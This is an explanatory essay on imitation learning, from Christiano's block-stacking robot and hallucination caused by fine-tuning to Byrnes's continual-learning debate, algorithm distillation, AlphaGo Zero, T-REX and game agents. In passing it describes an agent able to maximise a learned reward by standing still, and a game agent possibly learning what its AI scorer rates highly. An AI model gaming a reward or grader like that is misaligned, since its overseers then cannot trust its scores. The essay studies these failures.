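Later remedies need neither rewards nor an expert to consult. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the starting state of a run to find inputs that the learner should ignore. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the demonstrator was looking. A driver looks at the pedestrian and rarely at the brake light, so gaze gives evidence about the causes of the driver's actions that the actions alone don't.

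### A robot that copies only the failures

All these learners could in principle have done what the demonstrator did, but *Against mimicry* describes a robot that can't. A person successfully stacks blocks in about 3 seconds 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does.

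Christiano argues that, by many natural measures, the best imitation is to fail every time. If the person fails in 5% of trials and never succeeds slowly, a robot that always fails matches the person in 5% of trials, while one that always succeeds slowly never does. The failing robot is also slightly harder to tell from the person. If a judge sees one trial, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, the judge's best guess will be right 97.5% of the time with the failing robot and 100% of the time with the slow one.

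He also says that failing minimises the KL divergence, without specifying which way round. With the robot first, the divergence of the robot that always fails is

$$1 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.05} = 3.00$$

With the robot first, the divergence for the robot that always succeeds slowly is $\ln(1/0)$, which is infinite, because the person never succeeds slowly. It is also infinite for any mixture of slow successes and failures, so the robot that always fails scores best. With the person first, the divergence is infinite for both robots, because neither ever does what the person does 95% of the time.

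The comparison that puts the person first requires each robot to give every outcome some probability. Suppose each robot's policy gives its usual outcome a probability of 99.8% and each of the other two 0.1%.

| Robot | KL divergence, robot first | KL divergence, person first | Person first, with 0.1% on each unusual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.00 | infinite | 6.36 |
| Always succeeds slowly | infinite | infinite | 6.71 |

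The failing robot now scores better in this direction too. Neither robot gets credit for quick successes, so the comparison depends on the person's occasional failures, which only the failing robot reproduces.

This matters for distillation, where some developers use the version that puts the student first. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that this version heavily penalises a student for writing what the teacher would rarely write. The penalty could push a small model to abandon the only route by which it can solve a problem, if that route is longer than its teacher's. This is an extrapolation from the blocks, and the success of distillation suggests that students can usually follow their teachers closely enough to avoid the problem.

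The calculation also depends on how the trials are described. If each trial were recorded only as "stacked" or "collapsed", the robot could match the person exactly by stacking slowly 95% of the time. But someone has to decide that speed doesn't matter and collapsing does, which requires knowing what the person was trying to achieve.

Christiano proposes having the robot maximise an objective instead of matching the person's behaviour. It could infer the person's goal from the demonstrations and pursue it, or a rater could score how well each action reproduces what the person intended. Either method favours the slow success. He calls maximisation the only response people really understood at the time, but he wanted to avoid its possible problems and thought it worth trying to repair direct imitation.

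A simpler repair can work if the robot is slow because of its arm. The person can demonstrate with that arm by remote control, so the recordings will contain slow successes. If the robot is slow because of its software, a person operating the arm may still finish in 3 seconds, and the recordings will still lack slow successes.

### Copying the manner of a better model

Language models often learn from demonstrators that know more than they do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, other developers trained small open models on its answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations and answers.

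At first the copies looked excellent. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The copy had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt used a list 83% of the time.

The result was different for factual questions. The researchers used Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. They compared broad training on conversations with narrow training on about 6,000 similar questions and ChatGPT's answers.

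| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation made both models worse. Narrow imitation closed about two thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, which scored 31. Six thousand answers can't contain many of the facts in the test, so the models probably learned mostly how to give the short answers they already had.

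A model learns style easily because every example teaches it. A confident opening or a closing summary appears in thousands of answers, whereas a particular fact may appear in one. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, and that a better base model helps more than further imitation data. Evaluations that use crowd workers' ratings, as theirs did, can also mislead, because people without expertise in a subject may prefer a confident wrong answer.

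The paper's title now looks too sweeping. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* notes the recent success of on-policy distillation in teaching models to reason at length. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* cites work in which students matched a teacher trained with reinforcement learning just by fine-tuning on its texts, when both had started from the same base model. The 2023 results are consistent with that condition, since the early copies had far weaker base models than ChatGPT. A student that shares its teacher's base model already has most of the teacher's knowledge and mainly needs to learn how to use it.

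Reasoning may also be easier to copy than facts. A written solution shows each step, and the student may already be able to carry out most of them, whereas a fact such as the name of a town doesn't show how anyone knew it. But the same paper cites studies of agents in which single tasks transferred successfully and performance fell when several were combined.

### How imitation teaches a model to make things up

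Gudibande and colleagues warned that copying a better-informed model could teach the copy to guess. Suppose the demonstrator knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and admits ignorance on the other 10, while the learner knows only 60 of them. If the learner answers as often as the demonstrator, it has to make up 30 answers. This happens because the demonstrator says "I don't know" based on its own knowledge, not the learner's. A demonstrator who knew less than the learner would teach it to withhold answers it had.

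Here the hidden information is in the demonstrator's memory rather than on the driver's radio. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such hidden information on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* A "hallucination" is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

The researchers asked the model each question many times, with varied prompts and some randomness. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, as was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

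The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the models had not yet learned most of the unknown facts, and these facts did little harm. After 50 passes the models had memorised everything, and the harm was large. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test at the early stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions the base model had reliably answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

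Across all the runs, a simple formula predicted accuracy on the test well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,m$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned, and $m$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the training facts are known and half unknown, learning only the known half gives about 40.6%, and then learning the unknown half lowers this to 36.4%. Every training answer was true, so false demonstrations can't explain the decline.

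The experiment tests one model on short factual questions and counts any wrong answer as a sign of hallucination. Other work points to the same mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews a study in which fine-tuned models, when they couldn't answer a question, imitated the responses that their training data gave to unfamiliar questions. If those responses confidently give names and dates, the model does the same.

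Developers can stop training early or remove the facts the model doesn't know, and Gekhman and colleagues found that removing them greatly reduced the harm without lowering performance. Developers can also replace answers that rely on those facts with an admission of ignorance, so that the model learns to give one when a question is unfamiliar. For either kind of editing, they must first test what the model knows. Examples that suit one model may therefore teach a weaker one to guess, even if a careful expert wrote every answer. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by scoring the model's own answers.

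## Whether imitation can pass on the ability to learn

The demonstrators so far have had a fixed level of skill, but people improve. A graduate student who starts on an unfamiliar subject in January may be publishing on it by December. A model can imitate her work from either month, but it is much less clear that a copy of the January student, left to work for a year, would reach the December level by itself and keep improving. Language models get better at a task from examples and corrections in their input, which researchers call in-context learning. Continual learning is more demanding because the new knowledge has to last and later knowledge has to build on it.

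### What a copy with fixed weights would have to do

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in an essay in March 2026 that imitation can't pass on this ability. His argument has four premises:

- A continual learner changes its weights as it goes, and over millions of steps the changes build on one another.
- An imitator's weights stay fixed once its training ends.
- To keep improving as the learner does, the imitator must therefore reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while processing an input.
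- No practical network can do this for more than a few steps.

Byrnes's examples of continual learners are the human brain, AlphaZero (a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself) and the deep Q-network, which learned Atari games by trial and error. All three can start with almost no skill, become expert, and find strategies that nobody showed them. He distinguishes this kind of learning from keeping track of information, and says that no set of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert.

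Suppose a developer trains a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to imitate a deep Q-network learning the game *Breakout*. The training data records the Q-network's first million steps, which begin with random play. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it keep playing. The Q-network would keep changing its weights and might keep improving. Byrnes predicts that over the next ten million moves, the transformer would not come to play far better than anything in its recordings.

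Byrnes doesn't blame the imitative objective itself, because Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible program, would eventually identify the Q-network's learning algorithm and run it. But Solomonoff induction needs unlimited computing power. Training a transformer only finds the weights that best predict the recordings, and Byrnes doubts that any setting of the weights contains a second large learning algorithm that can run for millions of steps. He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few weight updates, so a copy might match what people learn in a minute. A developer could also have the system update its weights as it works, but Byrnes says the learning would then come from the updates, not from imitation.

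Byrnes doesn't conclude in the essay that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence, and he leaves open how much of present models' ability comes from imitation. In the discussion, he added that reinforcement learning can't teach a frozen network to learn continually either. Commenters reasonably replied that his argument is then mainly about transformers with fixed weights, however they were trained.

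### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes often illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. A developer removes everything related to linear algebra from a language model's training text, trains the model, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its input. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further.

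Byrnes's reason is that the textbook's concepts depend on one another. To understand eigenvectors, for example, a student must first understand how to multiply a vector by a matrix. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the number of layers limits how many new concepts the model can work out in sequence. The next pass starts with the same weights, so the model has to work through the textbook again. A student who returns to a chapter after a month understands more of it because her brain has changed. If she could send her notes back to her earlier self, Byrnes says, her earlier self would still need weeks of study to understand them.

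A frozen model could still follow parts of the textbook mechanically. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks but keeps on the same line. Multiplying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. The model could write out this arithmetic step by step. Byrnes grants that a language model could even carry out any computer program this way without understanding it. He doubts that it could choose useful steps on a new problem, because it has to make each choice in a single pass.

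Byrnes said nobody had run this experiment. A few months later, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tried something similar with the number zero. They removed digits and mathematical symbols from web text and trained a network the size of GPT-2 on the rest. They then trained it on 10,000 sums such as 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, in which the digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers like 10. The network failed on sums that used zero as a number, such as 2 + 6 + 0, although networks succeeded when other digits were held out in the same way. It improved substantially after further training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and the earlier training on language roughly halved the number of examples it needed.

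This result fits the claim that a model can learn a missing concept only by changing its weights. But nothing in the network's input explained zero, and the network had to answer without writing any intermediate steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a larger model could have learned the concept from a textbook.

*CL-bench* (2026) tests how well models learn from their input, using 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge from 500 accompanying texts. GPT-5.1, the best model in the original test, solved 23.7% of them. That is a poor result but far from the complete failure that Byrnes predicts for linear algebra. OpenAI has since released stronger models. Because the tasks were designed to be realistic, much of the new knowledge probably builds on concepts the models already had.

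### Written notes and stored activations

One commenter argued that a model can get around its limited number of layers by writing. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 100,000 layers of processing in sequence. It could work out part of what a matrix is, write a clear explanation and start from that explanation on later passes. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that its early layers can process easily, and to try another when one doesn't help.

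Byrnes replied that the notes just make the textbook longer. The model still has only one pass to understand the relevant part of the textbook and notes well enough to write a useful next token. He claims that no text, however long, could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

The commenter also proposed that stored activations could act like updated weights. A transformer keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has processed and uses them when processing later ones, so it doesn't have to work out an earlier explanation again. Another participant pointed out that a layer can use only what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. If the model reaches an insight at layer 80, layer 81 can use it when processing the next token, but layer 1 can get it only through written tokens. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17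 bits. The commenter accepted this but thought models might manage anyway.

Abreu and colleagues' results on two-hop facts support part of the case for notes, since writing down the middle step helped their model a great deal. But the facts it connected were already in its weights, while Byrnes's claim is about concepts that are not in a model's weights. Neither side of the discussion had a direct test of such concepts.

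The commenter last replied that automating AI research may not require much continual learning. Mathematics, statistics and computer science already have well-developed concepts, and many improvements to AI may need only new combinations of them. Byrnes agrees that models can do a great deal this way. He argues that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which he equates to a century of reading day and night, could complete eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new. They still disagree about how much models can do with existing concepts. The new mathematics that models produced in 2026 doesn't settle this, because a proof can be new without introducing a new concept.

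### Copying the learning histories of other programs

Researchers have tried to copy learning itself, in learners simpler than people. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and saved everything the learning program did, from early failures to late successes. They then trained a transformer by behaviour cloning to predict each action from the actions, observations and rewards before it. Because the program improves over time, the transformer must predict that improvement to predict the actions accurately.

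In one environment, Dark Room, the player moves around a 9-by-9 grid and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. It knows its position and gets a reward at the goal. In a harder version, it has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives $81^2 = 6{,}561$ possible tasks. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next on mostly new tasks. A second transformer, trained only on recordings of expert play, failed to explore and learn in most of the environments.

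The copy also learned faster than the program it imitated, partly because of how the researchers prepared the data. In one experiment they kept only every tenth attempt, so a history of 2,000 attempts became one of 200 that showed the same total improvement. The original program still ended with slightly better results.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation for this result, which at face value contradicts the premise that a frozen network can't reproduce the effect of another learner's weight changes. The tasks in Dark Room differ only in where the goal is, so a player can do well by wandering until it gets a reward and then returning to the same square on every later attempt. This also explains why copying experts failed. Experts always reach the goal, so their recordings never show what to do after failing. Stronger evidence, according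 to the critique, would be a model trained on Dark Room that could learn a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

Other details of the experiments support the simpler explanation. The transformer needed only the last two to four attempts in its input, so it can't have been simulating all the weight changes that the original program made over a much longer history. In a separate test with ten slot machines, the researchers moved most of the rewards from the odd-numbered machines to the even-numbered ones after training, and the transformer did nearly as well as the program it imitated. It had therefore learned to respond to the rewards in its input, but a short rule for returning to whichever machines gave rewards would also do that.

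Byrnes compares such results to a person who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game opponent, then uses the same trick to win in five minutes. The watcher has learned how to beat that opponent but hasn't learned how to learn. Byrnes proposes training the copy on recordings that stop before the original program has finished improving, then checking whether the copy goes beyond the best play it saw. A commenter thought another paper contained such a result but withdrew the claim after looking at the graph again. Another commenter cited *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which applies the method with a recurrent network, one that carries memory from step to step. Byrnes answered that none of the learning curves in the paper's opening figure shows the copy doing better than the teacher it had seen.

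### What a perfect copy of a learner would do

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfect imitator of learning histories does. If $x$ is the history so far and $M$ ranges over the possible tasks, the probability that it takes action $a$ is

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_M P(M \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, M)$$

The first factor is the probability that the task is $M$, given the history. The second is the probability that the original program would take action $a$ at this point in that task. Suppose the goal was equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the player has searched the left without finding it. The imitator can infer that the goal is on the right. But if the original program would still go left 40% of the time at this stage of its training, a perfect copy would too.

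In theory, a perfect copy improves at the same pace as its source and makes the same mistakes along the way. This is consistent with Byrnes's view that imitation is not the obstacle for an ideal learner. The derivation covers only histories that could occur in the training data, so it doesn't apply once the copy runs for longer than the recordings did.

Ma and colleagues also built a network whose design is relevant to the dispute about layers. When its input fills up, a second transformer compresses the history into a small block of memory, which the first transformer reads through its lowest layer. Processed information can thus return to the bottom of the stack without first becoming words. The researchers tested the network on slot machines, using recordings of 50 choices, then 50 meaningless steps, then 50 more choices. An ordinary transformer with an equally short input lost the first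 50 choices and had to explore again, but the new network retained them. When the researchers lengthened the interruption to 100 or 200 steps, the new network still matched the original program, while an ordinary transformer with a long input did much worse.

A frozen network can therefore keep learning from its own memory for longer than its training recordings lasted, at least in this case. But the program it copied chooses between machines using only each one's average payout and number of tries, so it needs to store just 20 numbers for ten machines. A deep Q-network learns by changing all its weights. Byrnes accepts that a recurrent memory with a billion numbers could in principle imitate a billion changing weights, but he expects that training would never find this solution and that running it would take far too much computation. The slot-machine results are on too small a scale to test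 these predictions.

Later work has found other limits on copied learning. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports that networks trained to imitate a learning algorithm tend to repeat its inefficient behaviour. It proposes having the network also predict how the environment will respond and plan with those predictions. This can improve on the original algorithm, but choosing plans by their expected reward is no longer pure imitation. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that training on histories from unchanging tasks may teach a network to keep relying on whatever worked before. A researcher has to notice when an old method has stopped working, so the recordings would need to include such cases.

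### Systems that keep changing their weights

Developers don't have to freeze a model's weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, says that to learn during use, a system must store what it learns, either in its weights or in some other memory that affects later behaviour. The survey describes one method, TTT-E2E, that updates parts of a language model by next-token prediction as the model reads a long text. The weights of such a system change during use, but its training objective is still imitation.

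*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods of storing new knowledge in a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. One method left the weights unchanged and rewrote the model's instructions after each round of practice. This raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared once the model moved on to biology. Another method updated the weights while keeping the model close to its own previous version. It was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Methods that compressed the input gave little lasting improvement.

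These results support Byrnes's view that notes are a poor substitute for changing the weights, but notes did help in one part of the comparison. When the model acted as an agent in a series of linked tasks, a written playbook and ordinary fine-tuning each raised its success rate at every series length, though success still fell as the series grew longer. The tasks probably needed few concepts that the model lacked, and the researchers supplied the new training material, so the study can't show whether a system could invent a new field and teach it to itself. Byrnes doubts that language models could do this even by training on their own output, although he would count such a system as a real continual learner.

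### Imitating people for longer

Cole Wyeth, who has proposed an approach to AI alignment based on imitating people, thinks imitation could also pass on the ability to learn. He wants a system trained only by imitation, with better algorithms that reproduce human behaviour over longer periods. Since people learn, a faithful copy would have to learn as they do.

Byrnes asked whether an imitator that had seen only AlphaZero's rise from a chess rating of 0 to 2500 through self-play could continue that rise to 3500. Wyeth answered that a future imitator could, if it had the same chess simulator and played about as many games. Byrnes thinks it could not, and that an imitator of scientists would fail for the same reason. In his view, in-context learning can capture what people work out in seconds but not what they work out over weeks and months, and only an objective other than imitation can supply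 the rest.

He also warned that adding a separate method of continual learning would produce an agent only partly trained by imitation. Anyone who trusted the agent because it imitated people would then have to show that the added learning hadn't changed its aims.

Wyeth replied that matching people would remain the only training objective, but the system could change its own weights as it worked, using an update rule learned through imitation. Suppose the training data include a student's work from January and from June. The system starts as a copy of the January student, studies the same material the student covered between those months while updating its weights, and then produces its own June work. Training adjusts the update rule until that work resembles the student's.

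Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle, if developers could write down a family of learning algorithms that included the human one and use imitation to find it. He added that they could then simply run many copies of the person. Wyeth's own condition is also demanding. He says developers would first need a very good continual learning algorithm to do the imitating. Imitation would then make an existing ability to learn resemble a person's, rather than create that ability.

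Getting enough data may be as hard as designing the algorithm. In the key-and-door environment, Laskin and colleagues' transformer showed no sign of learning on new tasks after training on 18 tasks or fewer, and performed best after training on 1,212 or 2,424. Those tasks differed only in the positions of a key and a door. Human learning varies far more, and few recordings capture everything a person read, tried and got wrong over years of study.

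## What imitation contributes to agents in games, robotics and computer use

Developers can record what people already do well, train an agent to copy it and let the agent improve by practising, even if they cannot record how people learn. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo this way to play the board game Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, so comparing the two programs helps to show what the human games contributed.

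### Go with and without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes both programs. AlphaGo had two networks. The first learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning, and the second learned to predict the winner from a position. To choose a move, AlphaGo looked ahead along the moves that the first network rated as likely and used the second to help evaluate the resulting positions. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

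AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played against itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by a single network. This search usually found stronger moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the loss for one position is

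$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

where $z$ is the actual result (+1 or −1), $v$ the network's prediction of it, $\pi_a$ the probability the search gives to move $a$, and $p_a$ the probability the network gives it. The second term is the cross-entropy loss used in behaviour cloning. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned by imitation too, but it imitated a stronger version of itself. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network a better player to copy. In the final version, the network had a rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with the search.

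After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design on amateurs' games from an online server. They used the same loss, but replaced the search's probabilities with the human's move and gave less weight to predicting the winner. They then tested both networks on professional games.

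| | Trained on human games | Self-taught for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network predicted people's moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Even a larger self-taught network that trained for 40 days predicted only 51.3% of the professionals' moves.

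Predicting a move and finding the best move are different tasks. A perfect player would fail the prediction test every time a professional made a mistake, and often when two moves were equally good. The self-taught network seems to have judged positions better even in games between people, since it predicted their winners more accurately. (One sentence in the paper says the opposite about winners, but the paper's own error figures show the self-taught network ahead.)

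Both players in the experiment looked ahead using a network that had learned from the results of games, so both had a way to judge success. The main difference was whose moves they learned from. The experiment therefore doesn't compare pure imitation with pure reinforcement learning.

### Working out what the demonstrators wanted

AlphaGo Zero could score its own games because Go has exact rules. Many tasks have no such rules, but a person may still be able to say which of two attempts went better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from such comparisons.

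T-REX starts with recordings ranked from worst to best. A network gives each moment of a recording a reward, and the sum over the recording is its total $\hat R$. The model's probability that recording $j$ ranks above recording $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{\hat R_j}}{e^{\hat R_i} + e^{\hat R_j}}$$

If $j$'s total is 2 points higher, this is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted order agrees with the given one. An agent then practises the task by reinforcement learning, using the learned reward in place of a real score.

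Suppose three recordings, ranked from worst to best, show players reaching 100, 200 and 300 metres in a running game. Behaviour cloning would produce a player that gets about as far as they do. A reward that fits the ranking may rise with distance, and an agent that maximises it would be rewarded for running past 300 metres. But the players who got furthest also stayed alive longest, so a reward for staying alive fits the ranking equally well, and an agent could maximise that reward by standing still in a safe place.

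Whether the agent outperforms the demonstrator depends on how wrong the reward is. Suppose that, after rescaling, the learned total is never more than $\delta$ away from the true one, and that the agent comes within $\eta$ of the highest learned total any policy could get. The agent's true score is at most $\delta$ below its learned score. Its learned score is at most $\eta$ below that of the truly best policy, and that policy's learned score is at most $\delta$ below its true one. The agent is therefore sure to beat the demonstrator if

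$$J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{demonstrator}} > 2\delta + \eta$$

where $J$ is the true score. With $\delta = 15$, $\eta = 5$ and a best possible score of 100, the agent scores at least 65. That guarantees an improvement on a demonstrator who scores 60, but not on one who scores 90. The hard part is keeping $\delta$ small, because the reward has to be accurate for behaviour better than anything in the recordings.

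In tests, T-REX significantly outperformed its demonstrators on Atari games and tolerated a modest number of ranking mistakes. It could also work without a human judge by using attempts from a learner that improved over time and ranking later ones above earlier ones. D-REX, a follow-up from the same year, creates its own ranking. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations by behaviour cloning, adds increasing randomness to the policy's actions, and ranks the noisier attempts lower.

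T-REX and D-REX both add information about success to the demonstrations. T-REX adds a ranking of the recordings, and D-REX adds the assumption that random actions make the demonstrator's behaviour worse. That assumption is reasonable for a competent driver but fails for a demonstrator who is no better than chance.

### Asking for high-scoring behaviour

A developer can also label the recorded actions as good or bad, train a model to imitate all of them given their labels, and then ask it only for good ones. The earlier example of three chess moves shows why the choice of label matters. Players choose A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A leads to a win 20% of the time, B 50% and C 80%.

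| What the model imitates | A | B | C | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All moves | 60% | 30% | 10% | 35.0% |
| Moves from games the player won | 34% | 43% | 23% | 46.6% |
| Moves with a better-than-average chance of winning | 0% | 75% | 25% | 57.5% |

Labelling moves by the result of the game gives the same probabilities as discarding the lost games. Move A stays common because players sometimes win despite it. In the last row, comparing each move's chance of winning with the players' average of 35% removes this luck. The new policy would average 57.5% in further games, and only C beats that, so a second round of labelling based only on those games would leave only C.

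Adding the labels, like discarding lost games, introduces a measure of success, so this isn't pure imitation. The training data must also include examples of the requested behavior. If no player had ever tried C, asking for good moves would not reliably produce it.

### Robots that practise what people showed them

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used such labels to train a robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*). The robot's model takes camera images and a written command and produces arm movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and then from demonstrations of each task.

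To label actions, the researchers trained a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If it predicts 100 remaining steps and then 85 after the robot takes 10 steps, the robot has saved 5 steps, whereas a second prediction of 95 would mean it had wasted 5. The system labels an action positive if it saves more steps than a threshold set for the task, and negative otherwise. The label is added to the model's input as a few words of text, and the robot always receives the positive label when deployed.

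The robot then practises. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and an operator sometimes takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. The system labels every correction positive. It then trains on all the data so far, including the failures, and the robot can practise again.

| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections | About 50% more successes per hour; over 90% of attempts successful |
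| Cardboard boxes | Two rounds, each of 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | About twice as many successes per hour; about 90% success in both folding and labelling |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections | 97% of attempts successful |

On espresso and a wider range of laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The wider laundry test measured button-up shirts, one of the hardest items, and was the only main task where the final success rate stayed below 90%. With the boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose well above the starting level after the second.

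Corrections alone would probably not have achieved this. Amin and colleagues note that operators can rescue a robot from large mistakes but can't guarantee consistent quality or improve subtle qualities such as speed. If every operator moves the arms slowly, averaging their demonstrations won't make the robot fast, but a measure that counts the remaining steps favours speed.

The comparisons also support keeping the bad actions and labelling them. A method that gave poor actions much less weight, which is close to copying only the good ones, had a reasonable success rate on the T-shirts and shorts but worked much more slowly, even though it trained on the same practice data.

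These results show that practice made the robot better than it was after imitation training. They compare the robot only with its earlier versions, so they don't show that it outperformed the operators it imitated. It did become reliable enough to make espresso for 13 hours straight.

### Learning to play from other people's videos

Robot demonstrations are expensive because somebody has to operate the robot, whereas players have already put huge numbers of game videos online. Most of these videos show the screen but not which buttons the player pressed. For *NitroGen* (2026), Magne, Awadalla and colleagues therefore collected videos in which the player displayed a picture of the controller with the pressed buttons lit up. A program read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames but was less exact with the joysticks.

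This gave 71,000 hours of recordings, but a model trained on all of them was inactive too often, because players often press nothing. The researchers kept only stretches in which the player was acting at least half the time, which left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They also covered the controller in the picture. Otherwise the model could have predicted the player's actions from it, as the driving network in an earlier example predicted braking from the dashboard light.

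The model was trained by behaviour cloning alone, and it takes a single frame as input and produces the next 16 controller actions. The researchers tested it on 30 tasks in ten games, such as beating a boss or reaching a certain place, with five attempts at each. Without game-specific training, it completed some tasks in many of the games. It did about as well in randomly generated levels as in fixed ones, so it can't have relied only on memorised layouts. But the test software pauses the game while the model computes its actions, an advantage human players don't have.

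The researchers tested how much the broad training helped with an unfamiliar game by leaving one game out, then training the model further on recordings of it. They compared this model with one trained only on those recordings. The broadly trained model completed 10% more tasks on average. With only 30 hours of recordings, the advantage reached 52% on one type of task. These are relative gains, so a 52% improvement would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%. They come from training on recordings of other games, as the model never learned from its own attempts.

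### Adding practice in unfamiliar games

Google DeepMind's game-playing agent learned from practice as well as imitation. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. It is a version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, trained further mostly on recordings of people playing 3D games. Some recordings came from pairs of players, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out, so each instruction came before the action it explained. The recordings didn't include the players' reasoning, so a larger Gemini model wrote reasoning and dialogue for a small set of examples. The agent was then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

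Without any of this game training, Gemini models completed only 3.2% to 7.0% of the tasks in the training games, even after considerable work on their instructions, so general knowledge from text and images was not enough. After training, the agent came close to experienced human players on average, though it was still weak at combat. This improvement combines the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. Training also lowered the agent's scores relative to the original model, by 8% in coding, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science.

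A separate experiment shows the effect of practice more clearly. The researchers put the agent in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in its training data, and gave it a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. Gemini watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. At first the agent succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it succeeded on all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played the game for hours.

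The researchers used Gemini's scores both to train the agent and to measure its progress, so some of this improvement could come from learning what Gemini rates highly. Another test makes it unlikely that this explains all of the improvement. After the agent had practised new tasks chosen by Gemini, the researchers gave it instructions for progressing through the game. It got much further than the agent without that practice and built a shelter within an hour, an achievement that doesn't depend on Gemini's scores.

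Training in computer-generated city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, also improved the agent's performance on most of the tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised.

### Recordings of office work

An agent with a screen, keyboard and mouse can also use ordinary software. The OpenCUA project of 2025 recorded people doing about 22,600 tasks in more than 200 applications and websites. As with the game agent, a language model added the reasoning that the recordings lacked. The largest model trained on this data completed 45% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, which tests work such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting on a real desktop.

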